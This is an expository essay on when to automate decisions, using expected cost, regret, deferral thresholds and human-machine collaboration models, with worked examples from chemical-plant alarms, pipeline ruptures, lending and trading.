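# Which decisions to automate: error costs, regret and the choice between people and machines

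## What it means to automate a decision, and what errors and regret are

To automate a decision is to give a machine some or all of a choice that a person used to make. People and machines both get these choices wrong, often in different ways, and decision theory (the study of how to choose under uncertainty) has two main measures for comparing the damage: expected cost and regret. Both can be applied to an alarm in a chemical plant, which may signal a real failure, such as a leak, or come from a bad sensor. Should the control room operator judge which it is, or should software do so and shut the unit down without asking?

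In January 2010, operators at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, wrongly dismissed an alarm as false. A production unit had just restarted after long maintenance with a blown rupture disc, a safety device that bursts to relieve pressure before the vessel explodes. Methyl chloride, a hazardous and extremely flammable gas, flowed through the disc and out of a badly placed drain hole inside the building. The burst disc had set off the alarm, but that alarm had a history of going off for nothing. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2011), the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, found that operators had come to see it as a nuisance they could safely ignore. A separate air monitor alerted the staff five days after production began, by which time about 2,000 pounds of gas had escaped.

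### Four outcomes and their costs

Whoever judges the alarm, there are four ways it can go.

| | Real failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Hit | False positive (false alarm) |
| Keep running | False negative (miss) | Correct rejection |

A false positive is acting on a threat, fault or condition that is not there, and a false negative is failing to act on one that is. Sensors and the people who read them make these errors separately. At Belle, the sensor correctly detected the burst disc, but the operators missed it because the sensor's earlier false positives had led them to disregard it.

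The base rate is how often the fault occurs among all cases, before anyone looks at the evidence in the case at hand. If a case is one alarm, the base rate can be very low. A pipeline safety expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* said that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false, a round number based on experience rather than a count, but one that gives the scale. The article is about Line 6B, an oil pipeline that ruptured in Michigan in July 2010. The control room wrongly attributed the alarms to column separation, a gap of vapour in the oil. The mistake was understandable, because the line had had three such episodes in the previous twelve months. According to *Compliance verification*, by Canada's pipeline regulator of the time, the National Energy Board, staff misread the alarms for 17 hours and tried twice to restart the line, until somebody telephoned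 to report the rupture.

An error cost is the loss that an analyst assigns to one false positive or one false negative (a miss), on a scale common to both. The loss from a false positive is easier to overlook than the loss from a miss, and Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, complains that safety engineers do overlook it. A spurious trip, which is an automatic shutdown without an emergency, stops production. People must then investigate and restart the process, and they can make new mistakes while doing so. If spurious trips happen often enough, operators stop trusting the system and may bypass it. A false positive can therefore make a later miss more likely, as at Belle, and a table that assigns a loss to each error separately will leave out this effect.

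Equipment design often trades one error for the other. Ye describes a pipeline with two shut-off valves in series. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so a miss requires both to stick. Either can also close for no reason, so spurious closures are twice as frequent as with one valve. Requiring two sensors to agree before a trip has the opposite effect. It reduces spurious trips, but a miss requires only one dead sensor. With three sensors and a rule that any two suffice, both errors become rarer than with one sensor. The spurious trip rate falls to roughly βλ, where λ is the rate for one sensor and β is the share of failures that affect all the sensors at once. If each sensor gives a spurious reading once in ten years and β is 5 percent, there is one spurious trip in about 200 years. Better information can therefore lower both error rates, but it costs money.

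Expected cost puts these quantities together: it is the sum of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that shutting down costs $20,000 if nothing is wrong and $100,000 if the failure is real (the repair included), while running on costs nothing if nothing is wrong and $1 million if the failure is real. Write *p* for the probability that the alarm is real. In thousands of dollars:

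- expected cost of shutting down = 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*)
- expected cost of running on = 1,000*p*

At a base rate of 1 percent, shutting down costs an average of $20,800 per alarm, and continuing to run costs $10,000. On these invented figures, someone who knew only the base rate would do better to ignore every alarm than to obey every one. That is uncomfortable, given what happened at Belle, but it helps to explain why sensible people come to ignore alarms.

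The result depends on *p*, so the person or machine supplying *p* must be calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Software that labels 100 alarms "80 percent likely to be real" is calibrated at that level if about 80 of them are real, and overconfident if only 40 are.

### Why accuracy cannot settle who should decide

Operators and software both look at more than the base rate (the prior probability of failure), so choosing between them depends on whose mistakes do less harm. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, list what an expected-value comparison needs: the probabilities of misses and false alarms for the person and for the machine, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the base rate. The costs, benefits and base rate are set by the plant, so only the error probabilities depend on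 who decides.

An average accuracy figure throws most of this away. Take 1,000 alarms, of which 10 are real, and the same costs as before.

| Who decides | Hits | Misses | False positives | Correct rejections | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2 | 8 | 12 | 978 | 98% | $8.44 million |
| Software | 9 | 1 | 19 | 971 | 98% | $2.28 million |
| Nobody (ignore every alarm) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 99% | $10 million |

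The operator and the software each make 20 errors, but the software makes seven fewer misses and seven more needless shutdowns. The choice between them therefore depends only on whether a miss costs more than a needless shutdown. Here, missing a failure costs $900,000 more than catching it, while a needless shutdown costs $20,000, so the software is the better choice. If the leak were harmless and a shutdown ruined a week's production, the operator would be the better choice, even though the accuracy figures would be the same. Ignoring everything is the most accurate of the three policies and also the most expensive.

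A tie in accuracy also disappears when the base rate changes. If 100 of the 1,000 alarms are real, and each decider's rates of missing real failures and reacting to false alarms stay the same, the operator's accuracy drops to about 91 percent and the software's to about 97 percent. Accuracy measured at one plant is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at another where failures are more common, but the two error rates may carry over.

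### Regret in three senses

Regret starts from the same losses and asks how much of each one the decider could have avoided. It is the difference between the loss from the choice made and the loss from the best available choice in the same circumstances. The losses from the plant example, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Loss | Real failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 100 | 20 |
| Keep running | 1,000 | 0 |
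| Best available | 100 | 0 |

Subtracting the bottom row from each row above it, column by column, gives the regrets:

| Regret | Real failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 20 |
| Keep running | 900 | 0 |

Shutting down for a real failure costs $100,000 but carries no regret, because no better choice was available. The failure itself was bad luck. The amounts left in the table are the part of the loss caused by the decision.

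If the probabilities are known, minimizing expected regret picks the same action as minimizing expected cost, because calculating regret subtracts the same amount from both actions' costs in each state. At a base rate of 1 percent, the expected regret is $19,800 for shutting down and $9,000 for running on, and the $10,800 gap equals the gap between their expected costs. Regret becomes a separate tool when nobody trusts the probabilities. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is $20,000 for shutting down and $900,000 for running on, so this rule picks shutting down, whereas minimizing expected cost at a 1 percent base rate picks running on.

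Researchers who study learning systems use "regret" for a running total. Suppose new software shuts the unit down over a false alarm (regret 20), then ignores a real one (900), then rightly ignores a false one (0). Its cumulative regret after three alarms is 920. A system that has to learn from its mistakes will accumulate some regret at the start, so it is useful to check whether the total levels off with experience or keeps climbing at the same rate. The total also depends on what the system is compared with. Much of this work uses the best fixed rule the system could have followed throughout, since no learner could choose the action that looks best in hindsight every time.

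Regret is also a feeling, which people anticipate and try to avoid. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell and Peter Fishburn, built this anticipated regret into formal models of choice in 1982. Consider an offer of $40 for certain, or $100 for guessing a coin toss correctly and nothing for guessing wrong. The toss is worth $50 on average. Someone who takes the $40 will usually never see the coin land, and so has nothing to feel bad about. If the coin will be tossed in any case, they may learn that their guess would have won. Experiments with lotteries have found that what people expect to learn afterwards can change what they choose. Someone who takes the $40 when their guess would have been right has a numerical regret of $60 whether or not they see the coin, but the feeling depends on finding out.

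The difference matters in a control room. An operator who dreads explaining a pointless shutdown may keep the plant running when stopping has the lower expected cost, and one who has lived through a leak may shut it down when running has the lower expected cost. Neither operator is minimising regret as the table defines it.

### Four choices inside "automating"

Asking whether to automate the alarm decision runs together several questions with different answers.

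A plant can automate a whole task. An automatic high-level trip on a storage tank, for example, stops the pump and closes the valves when the liquid reaches a set height, without anyone having to act. The alternative is a chain that includes an operator. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes that chain as sensors, an alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator then works. It measures the chain by its probability of failure on demand, which is the miss rate of the whole chain, including the operator. British practice accepts an operator even in functions that must fail less than one time in ten. But the guidance gives no figure for the operator's reliability and leaves that to specialist assessment. Sheridan and Parasuraman's comparison requires this number, among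 others, and it is hard to obtain. In a summary published by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, regulators report that sites differ in the evidence they offer that their operators would notice an alarm, understand it and respond in time on a working plant. Inspections often find operators who misread an alarm or are unsure what to do about it.

Operators add very little to the handling of some alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* asks that every alarm have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. If the response is fixed in advance, the operator only has to judge whether the alarm is real, but that still takes time and attention. Staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales had no time or attention to spare in July 1994, when alarms kept coming for five hours before an explosion. A checklist in *Alarm handling*, from the oil and gas industry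 group HPOG, asks companies whether some of their alarms prompt operators to do things a machine should do.

A company can also automate only some cases. Software might dismiss or act on the alarms it can classify with confidence and pass the rest to the operator. The confidence level below which it passes an alarm on is called the deferral threshold. The operator then sees fewer but harder alarms, so an error rate measured on the old mix no longer describes the job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue more generally, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

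A machine can also be set to act unless a person vetoes it. Suppose the software announces a shutdown and carries it out after sixty seconds if nobody cancels. The sensor, the software and the operator may be the same as in a plant where the operator has to approve each shutdown, but the two plants differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. A distracted operator causes a miss if shutdowns need approval, and a shutdown, needed or not, if they go ahead without a veto. At Belle the default was to keep running, and the plant did so for five days. A veto is worth having only if the operator can tell a real alarm from a false one within sixty seconds, which someone has to check for the plant in question.

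The remaining choice is when to automate. Wiring the Belle alarm to an automatic shutdown would have caught the burst disc. It would also have stopped the unit for every false alarm in that sensor's history, and the plant would probably have disconnected it. The Chemical Safety Board faulted DuPont for a poor alarm design and for not fixing the nuisance alarm promptly, and the plant needed to make that repair before it could sensibly automate the shutdown. Waiting also lets a plant run the software alongside the operator for a year, with no power to act, and record what it would have done. That record gives a fair estimate of the software's false positives but a much worse estimate of its misses, because a plant with 300 alarms a year and a base rate of 1 percent will have only about three real failures to learn from.

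## Expected-cost rules for dividing decisions between people and machines

The error rates, costs and base rate that Sheridan and Parasuraman ask for combine into one average cost per case for each candidate, and their criterion gives the task to the cheaper one. Write *r* for the base rate, *M* for the cost of a miss and *F* for the cost of a false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. A decider who misses a share *m* of real faults, and acts in a share *f* of the cases with no fault, costs on average

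*r* × *m* × *M* + (1 − *r*) × *f* × *F*

Suppose a missed fault at a plant costs 1,000 and acting on a false alarm costs 10, in any unit. The operator misses 20 percent of real faults and acts on 2 percent of false alarms, while the machine misses 5 percent and acts on 10 percent. If 1 percent of cases are real faults, the machine's expected cost per case is 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.50 from misses plus 0.99 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.99 from false alarms, or 1.49 in total. The operator's is 2.00 from misses plus 0.20 from false alarms, or 2.20 in total.

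| Base rate | Operator | Machine | Ignore every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.20 | 1.49 | 10.00 |
| 0.53% | 1.26 | 1.26 | 5.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.40 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Real faults are one-tenth as common in the bottom row as in the top one, so the machine's extra false alarms cost more than the misses it avoids. At a fault rate of 0.1 percent, using the machine costs slightly more than ignoring every alarm.

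The machine raises 8 more false alarms per 100 cases without a fault and misses 15 fewer faults per 100 real ones. Since a false alarm costs a hundredth as much as a miss, the two options break even when the odds of a real fault are (0.08 / 0.15) × (10 / 1,000), or about 0.0053. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing only whether the base rate is above or below 0.53 percent. If nobody can tell, minimax regret is the usual fallback.

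The choice also depends on the cost estimates. At a base rate of 1 percent, the machine has the lower expected cost only if a miss costs at least 53 times as much as a false alarm, and the example assumes 100 times. If the plant has overestimated the cost of a miss by a factor of two, the operator has the slightly lower expected cost, 1.20 against 1.24. The plant can skip estimating these costs only when one decider makes fewer errors of both kinds.

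### The machine's setting may matter more than the machine

The comparison takes both pairs of error rates as fixed, but an engineer can usually change the machine's. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates two factors that are combined in an error rate. These are sensitivity, which is how well a decider can tell a real fault from a false alarm, and the response criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before the decider acts. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies this theory to a person working with an automated detector and lets the two differ in both sensitivity and criterion.

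The theory's basic version assumes that the evidence follows one bell curve when a fault is present and another of equal width when there is none. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. On that assumption, the machine in the example has a sensitivity of 2.93 and the operator 2.90. They are almost equally good at telling faults from noise, but the machine acts on weaker evidence.

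The best criterion depends on the base rate and the costs. A decider should act when the evidence is at least (1 − *r*)/*r* × *F*/*M* times as likely under a real fault as under none. This threshold is about 1 at a base rate of 1 percent and about 10 at 0.1 percent. If the engineers reset the machine for the lower base rate, it misses about 25 percent of faults and acts on about 1.2 percent of empty alarms. Its cost falls from 1.05 to 0.37 per case, slightly below the operator's 0.40. The operator's large advantage in the bottom row of the table therefore came mostly from the machine's badly set criterion.

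At a base rate of 1 percent, an operator who learned to act on weaker evidence could also get down to about 1.47, slightly better than the machine at its current setting. Changing a setting is easier than retraining a shift, but a plant can't tell which is the better detector by comparing its operators with a machine at the factory setting.

### When to ask about a single case

So far one decider has handled every case, but software can also decide the clear cases and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. The rule for this split comes from work on machines that read printed characters. In an early paper, Chow let such a machine either identify a character or reject it, choosing whichever option minimized expected risk. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then set out the optimum rule for rejecting and how errors and rejections trade off under it. If a wrong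 answer costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the machine should reject whenever the probability of its best answer is no higher than 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version: answer yes above 1 − *c*, answer no below *c*, and reject in between. With *c* = 0.2, the cut-offs are 0.8 and 0.2. The machine answers yes whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so it needs accurate probabilities only around the cut-offs.

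Chow's trade-off also lets a plant estimate errors from rejections without checking which answers were wrong, provided the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose lowering *c* from 0.06 to 0.05 makes the software reject another 200 cases. Each had a 5 to 6 percent chance of a wrong answer, so the change avoids 10 to 12 errors on average.

For a machine that can ask a person, rejection means paying for the person's time. Let *p* be the machine's chance of being right on this case, *w* the cost of an error and *c* the labour cost of asking, now in the same units as *w*. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *w*. Asking costs *c*, if the person always gets it right. The machine should ask when *c* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *w*, which rearranges to

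*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

The right-hand side is the deferral threshold, which is 0.95 when *w* = 100 and *c* = 5. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other when the machine's confidence is calibrated. They also compare language models against it and find that different models depart from it in different ways.

A single threshold assumes that both kinds of error cost the same. At the plant they don't, and the rule needs two cut-offs. Let *r* now be the probability that this particular alarm is real. Ignoring the alarm costs *r* × 1,000 on average, acting on it costs (1 − *r*) × 10, and asking costs, say, 2. Asking is cheapest when *r* lies between 0.2 percent and 80 percent. The software may therefore ignore an alarm only if the probability that it is false is above 99.8 percent, but may shut down if the probability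 that it is real is above 80 percent.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study two cut-offs under a fixed budget of reviews. When the aim is accuracy, the value of reviewing a case is the smaller of *r* and 1 − *r*, so reviewers should take the cases nearest to 50 percent. They leave aside unequal costs, which change the answer a good deal. On the plant's costs, a review is worth most at a probability of about 1 percent, where ignoring the alarm and acting on it both cost 9.9 on average. At 50 percent, acting costs only 5, so a team that reviewed the "most uncertain" alarms first would spend its time on less valuable reviews.

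In their simulations, Muric and Minton drew 10,000 scores at a time from three artificial distributions and found that moving the lower cut-off changed the number of correctly identified positives much more than moving the upper one. They attribute this to the shape of the distributions. But their measure counts a true positive the same whether the machine or a reviewer accepts it, so moving the upper cut-off cannot change the result under any distribution. The upper cut-off does affect the number of false positives, which at a plant are needless shutdowns.

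### Fallible people, delays and biased confidence

Muric and Minton assume a perfect reviewer, as the simple threshold does. The operators at Belle and in the Line 6B control room were not perfect, and asking them took time during which gas or oil kept escaping. Let *q* be the person's error rate and *d* the cost of the delay. Asking now costs *c* + *d* + *q* × *w*, since the person's mistakes do as much damage as the machine's. The machine should ask when

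*p* < 1 − *q* − (*c* + *d*)/*w*

With *w* = 100, *c* = 5 and no delay, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.91 if the person is wrong 4 percent of the time. Adding a delay cost of 10 lowers it to 0.81. Under the same rule, the person has to be right more often than the machine by at least (*c* + *d*)/*w*, which is 15 percentage points here. If the machine has an 80 percent chance of being right, the case should go only to someone who is right more than 95 percent of the time on such cases.

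The operator's error rate on the cases the machine passes on is difficult to establish. If the operator's 4 percent comes from all alarms and the true figure for these harder cases is 20 percent, the threshold with the delay included is 0.65. Using the average figure would raise it to 0.81, and the plant would lose money on every case between 0.65 and 0.81 that went to the operator. The cost of delay also varies, since a minute spent on a possible leak costs more than a minute spent on a possible sensor fault. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection differs from case to case. That cost can include both the person's error rate and the delay, but these are hard to estimate for each kind of case.

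The machine's own estimate can be wrong too. If it overstates its chance of being right by a constant 5 points, a threshold of 0.95 leads it to act whenever its true chance is 0.90 or more. When the true chance is 0.92, acting costs 8 on average, while asking costs 5. If it understates its chance by 5 points, its effective threshold is 1.00 and it asks about everything, including cases it would get right 99 times in 100. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove more generally that expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction.

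How much the cost rises depends on how the cases are distributed. Neither bias in this example can waste more than 5 on any one case. But if nine alarms in ten are easy, the underconfident machine wastes money on nearly all of them, while the overconfident one does so only on the few between 0.90 and 0.95. The plant can easily correct a constant bias by moving the threshold by the same 5 points. If the bias is positive for some alarms and negative for others, it can average out to zero, and then no single adjustment will help.

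### Dhar's map and its automation frontier

For managers who have dozens of decisions to sort, Dhar (2016), in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, offers a quicker method than a formula for each. He plots each decision problem by its cost per error and its predictability, meaning how much better than chance the best available system does. An upward-sloping line, the "automation frontier", separates the problems fit for machines from those that people should keep. The more an error costs, the more predictable the problem has to be for a machine to handle it.

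Long-term investing is at the unpredictable end, where Dhar thinks neither people nor machines do better than chance. High-frequency trading is only a little more predictable, but an error costs little, and firms have largely automated it. Predicting diabetes is on the human side, since a missed case can lead to the loss of a limb and the systems of the time missed too many cases and raised too many false alarms. Better data moves a problem towards automation, while heavier regulation moves it away by raising the cost of an error. These positions are Dhar's judgments from 25 years of building prediction systems rather than measurements.

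The deferral rule also gives a frontier, but one that depends on the person's accuracy, which Dhar's map leaves out. If the person's error rate is still 4 percent and asking still costs 5, including delay, a machine that is right 91 percent of the time should decide when an error costs less than 100. At 95 percent accuracy the limit is 500, and at 95.9 percent it is 5,000. At 96 percent there is no limit, because the machine is as accurate as the person and asking adds an expense without preventing any errors. The frontier should therefore slope upwards, as Dhar has it, but it should also curve and become vertical at the person's accuracy. One of the two frontiers Dhar draws is straight, and when the cost per error is high enough, it leaves the decision with a person who is wrong more often than the machine would be.

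The map compares the machine with chance, so its main omission is the person's error rate. If people do no better than chance at long-term investing, handing it to a machine would lose nothing, even though the predictability axis makes it look like a poor candidate for automation. The map also has a single axis for the cost of misses and false alarms, which Dhar discusses separately for diabetes. It leaves out delay, which alone would rule a person out of high-frequency trading. Because each problem is one point, the map cannot show that a machine might handle the easy nine-tenths of diabetes screening and pass the rest to a person.

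Dhar worries most about edge cases, which are new to the machine. People apply common sense to them, but nobody can be sure what the machine has learned or how it will act. The deferral rule has the same weakness because it relies on the machine's calibration, and there is no track record for checking that calibration on cases that have never come up.

### When a person decides with a machine's advice

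Often the machine only gives advice, and a person decides. The person's error rate then depends partly on that advice, so *q* is no longer a fixed number that a plant can look up.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this case. Someone has to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how fast gas is escaping, and the loss is the square of the error. There are many small, independent clues, some held by the person and some by the machine. The more clues either has, the higher the precision of its estimate (precision is 1 divided by the variance). The model's key number is the overlap, λ, the share of the machine's clues that the person already has.

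Let *B* be the precision of the background knowledge that everyone starts with, *H* the precision of the person's information and *A* that of the machine's. The expected losses are:

- person alone: 1/(*B* + *H*)
- machine alone: 1/(*B* + *A*)
- person with advice, combining it perfectly: 1/(*B* + *H* + *N*)

Here *N*, the precision of what the machine adds to the person's information, equals (1 − λ)² / (1/*A* − λ²/*H*). A person who combines the machine's advice perfectly with their own information never does worse than they or the machine would alone, because they can ignore advice that adds nothing.

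Real people tend to double-count. Suppose the operator reads a pressure gauge, the software reads the same gauge, and both conclude that there is a leak. An operator who takes this as two independent confirmations will be too sure. Psychologists and economists call the mistake correlation neglect, and experiments have found it in several settings. With *T* = *B* + *H* + *A*, the expected loss of someone who treats all the machine's information as new is

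1/*T* + 2λ*A*/*T*²

The extra term grows with the overlap. The table sets *B* and *H* to 1.

| Machine's precision | Overlap | Person alone | Machine alone | Perfect combination | Double-counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.511 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.211 |

When the person and the machine are equally good and share few clues, the pair beats either alone, and double-counting does hardly any harm. When they share most of their clues, a perfect combination would still gain a little, but a person who double-counts does worse with the machine's advice than without it. In the bottom row, where the machine is much stronger, the person still has something to add, but double-counting loses more than that contribution gains, so the machine does better on its own.

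With these values and 20 percent overlap, a person who double-counts improves on the machine alone until the machine's precision reaches about 3.1. At 67 percent overlap the limit is about 1.1, and if the machine's precision is below about 0.7, its advice makes the person worse than having no advice. Above 75 percent overlap, the pair is never the best choice, whatever the machine's precision. A company in that position should leave the decision with the person until the machine is better, and then automate it.

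The same mistake is easier to see in a yes-or-no decision. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the doctor and the machine each catch 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 percent. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1 percent, which may well justify treatment. But if the machine's flag repeats the doctor's because both rest on the same test, the probability stays at 6.5 percent. A doctor who treats the two flags as independent will believe the probability is 83.1 percent and treat a patient who is most likely healthy.

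Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice as machines improve, unless people get better at using them. This goes somewhat further than their model supports. In the model, a machine can reach only some of the clues, and its precision stops rising once it has used them all. If the person holds many clues that the machine cannot reach, such as the smell in the building or what the last shift said, the machine alone may never be the best choice. The opposite claim, that a person who combines perfectly always adds value, leaves out the person's wages. In the bottom row of the table, perfect combination improves on the machine by only 0.002, which few employers would pay for. Nearly everything in the model depends on the overlap, which Amin and colleagues have yet to measure in any workplace.

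### Splitting the loss into failure, spread and severity

The rules so far take the machine's error rate as given and ask who should decide. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, look at what happens after the machine has gone wrong. They write the expected loss from a decision as three factors multiplied together:

probability of a failure × probability that the failure spreads into harm × average severity of the harm

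Only the middle factor, the spread, depends on how automated the system is. It is the chance that a wrong output takes effect before anyone stops it. A company can lower that chance with approval steps, kill switches and faster detection. Srivastava and Sah argue that companies spend too much on making models more accurate and too little on these controls.

Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. The model fails on 3 percent of them, and a failure that takes effect costs $50,000. With full automation, 85 percent of failures take effect, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application, or $1.275 million a month. With human review, 15 percent take effect, and the expected loss falls to $225,000 a month. If the review costs $100,000 a month, it leaves the lender $950,000 a month better off. Srivastava and Sah chose all these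 figures for illustration, including the crucial 85 and 15 percent.

Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, after a configuration error in newly installed software reactivated old, unused code. They rate the firm's automation at 0.9, use that as the probability of spread, set the maximum exposure at $500 million, and work backwards from the loss to a failure probability of about 0.98. But this treats the loss from one bad day as an expected loss, which is an average over all the days on which something might have gone wrong. A firm with a 1 percent chance of failure could have lost as much in one day. Their figures don't clearly favour oversight either. They calculate that better oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83 percent and better testing by 90 percent, but both results follow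 from assumed improvements.

The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. It includes a loss only when the machine has failed first, so it assigns no loss when a loan officer rejects a good applicant whom the model had approved. This amounts to setting *q* to zero, which biases the comparison towards human review.

A larger problem is the assumption that automation leaves the machine's failure rate unchanged. A company can treat the failure rate and the spread as separate targets for spending only if this assumption holds. Srivastava and Sah think it plausible where one team builds and tests the model and another decides how to deploy it, but they also describe how it can be wrong. A company may test a system harder because it will run unattended, which lowers the failure rate. An automated system may also handle many more decisions and run into more unusual ones, which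 raises the rate. They suggest that the high level of automation at Knight may itself have discouraged careful testing.

Srivastava and Sah hold that deployment still matters for risk if the assumption fails, and that only the split between the factors would change. This is true of Knight, where automation would have raised both the failure rate and the spread, but not of cases where automation brings better testing. If the lender tested its unattended model so thoroughly that failures dropped from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, full automation would lose $212,500 a month. That is less than the $225,000 lost under human review, even before counting the reviewers' pay. The break-even failure rate is about 0.53 percent excluding the cost of review and 0.76 percent including it. The advice can therefore reverse, depending on how automation affects the failure rate. Nobody has measured that effect,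 and Srivastava and Sah leave all empirical tests to later work.

Automation can also weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to catch its failures. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization that decides how much practice to give its human checkers. The better the automated checker, the less human skill adds while it works, so the organization gives people less practice. In their illustration, the organization detects 86.8 percent of errors with the least informative automated checker and 99.3 percent with the most informative one. When the automated checker first breaks down, detection falls to 75.0 percent in the first case and 21.5 percent in the second. Retraining closes most of the gap within ten periods, but errors get through in the meantime.

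These numbers come from a model. The closest field evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by Gan and Gan, of doctors looking for adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, during colonoscopies. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or less effort could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a lender that automates for some years and then brings its reviewers back cannot assume they will still catch 85 percent of failures. If they catch half, the expected loss rises from $225 to $750 per application.

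The deferral threshold has the same problem, and it reinforces itself. If lack of practice raises the operator's error rate from 4 to 10 percent, the threshold without a delay cost falls from 0.91 to 0.85. The machine then refers fewer cases to the operator, who gets even less practice. Each step minimizes expected cost on the day, but the operator eventually makes too many errors to be worth consulting.

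A plant can avoid this by counting practice as part of the cost of automating. In Gan and Gan's illustration, keeping enough skill to detect half of all errors during any breakdown adds about 15 percent to costs with the best checker and nothing with the two weaker ones. Letting people's false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 percent during a breakdown also raises detection at the start from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, with no extra skill. American nuclear regulators set a minimum amount of practice rather than leaving it to a cost calculation. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning to the controls.

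## Minimax regret when the probabilities are unknown

Expected cost can choose between the operator and the machine only once somebody supplies a base rate. Suppose the plant has two estimates of how many alarms are real, 0.1 percent from the sensor's manufacturer and 0.9 percent from a similar plant, and no good reason to prefer either. The error rates and error costs are the same as in the expected-cost example, which gives these costs per case:

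| Cost | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.9% | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1.049 | 1.441 | 1.441 |
| Operator | 0.400 | 1.998 | 1.998 |
| Cheaper of the two | 0.400 | 1.441 | |

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for such cases between 1939 and 1950: take the option whose worst cost is smallest. Here that is the machine. In 1951 Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed applying the same test to regret, which is the minimax regret rule. The regrets are:

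| Regret | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.9% | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.649 | 0 | 0.649 |
| Operator | 0 | 0.557 | 0.557 |

The operator is the better choice under Savage's rule. Both answers stay the same if the base rate could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 percent, because the largest cost and the largest regret still occur at one end of the range.

The rules disagree because both deciders cost more when real faults are common. Wald's rule therefore compares them only at 0.9 percent and ignores the operator's large advantage at 0.1 percent. Costs that nobody can avoid can also change the choice under Wald's rule. Suppose a low base rate means that the sensors are worn and the plant must spend 2 per alarm to recalibrate them, whoever decides. The costs at 0.1 percent rise to 3.049 for the machine and 2.400 for the operator, and Wald's rule switches to the operator. Yet the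 recalibration is irrelevant to who should judge the alarms, and it leaves every regret unchanged. Wald's rule makes more sense for a plant that a cost of 1.998 per case would bankrupt, because its survival depends on the total loss and not only the avoidable part.

### Dividing the cases at random

The plant need not give every alarm to the same decider. Let it send a random share *s* to the machine and the rest to the operator. If the base rate is 0.1 percent, the regret is 0.649 × *s*, from the cases that should have gone to the operator. If it is 0.9 percent, the regret is 0.557 × (1 − *s*), from the cases that should have gone to the machine. Raising *s* increases one and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

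*s* = 0.557 / (0.557 + 0.649) = 0.46

If the plant automates 46 percent of cases, its regret is about 0.30 at either base rate, compared with 0.557 for the operator alone. Whichever base rate is true, the plant will give about half its alarms to the wrong decider, but it no longer risks misassigning all of them.

This split differs from the deferral rule's, which sends the doubtful cases to a person. Here the alarms have to be assigned at random, because if the machine took the easy ones, the average error rates of the machine and the person would no longer apply to the alarms each one handled.

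Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, worked out the same split for a planner who chooses between two treatments for a large group of patients who look alike. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) gives the general formula. Each option's share is the other option's largest regret divided by the sum of the two largest regrets, and the regret that remains is the product of those two regrets divided by their sum. Savage's rule leads to a split whenever each option would be better in some possible circumstances. Wald's rule does not if both options have their highest cost in the same circumstances, as they do at this plant. Someone who minimizes expected cost never needs to split, because an average of two costs cannot be lower than the smaller one.

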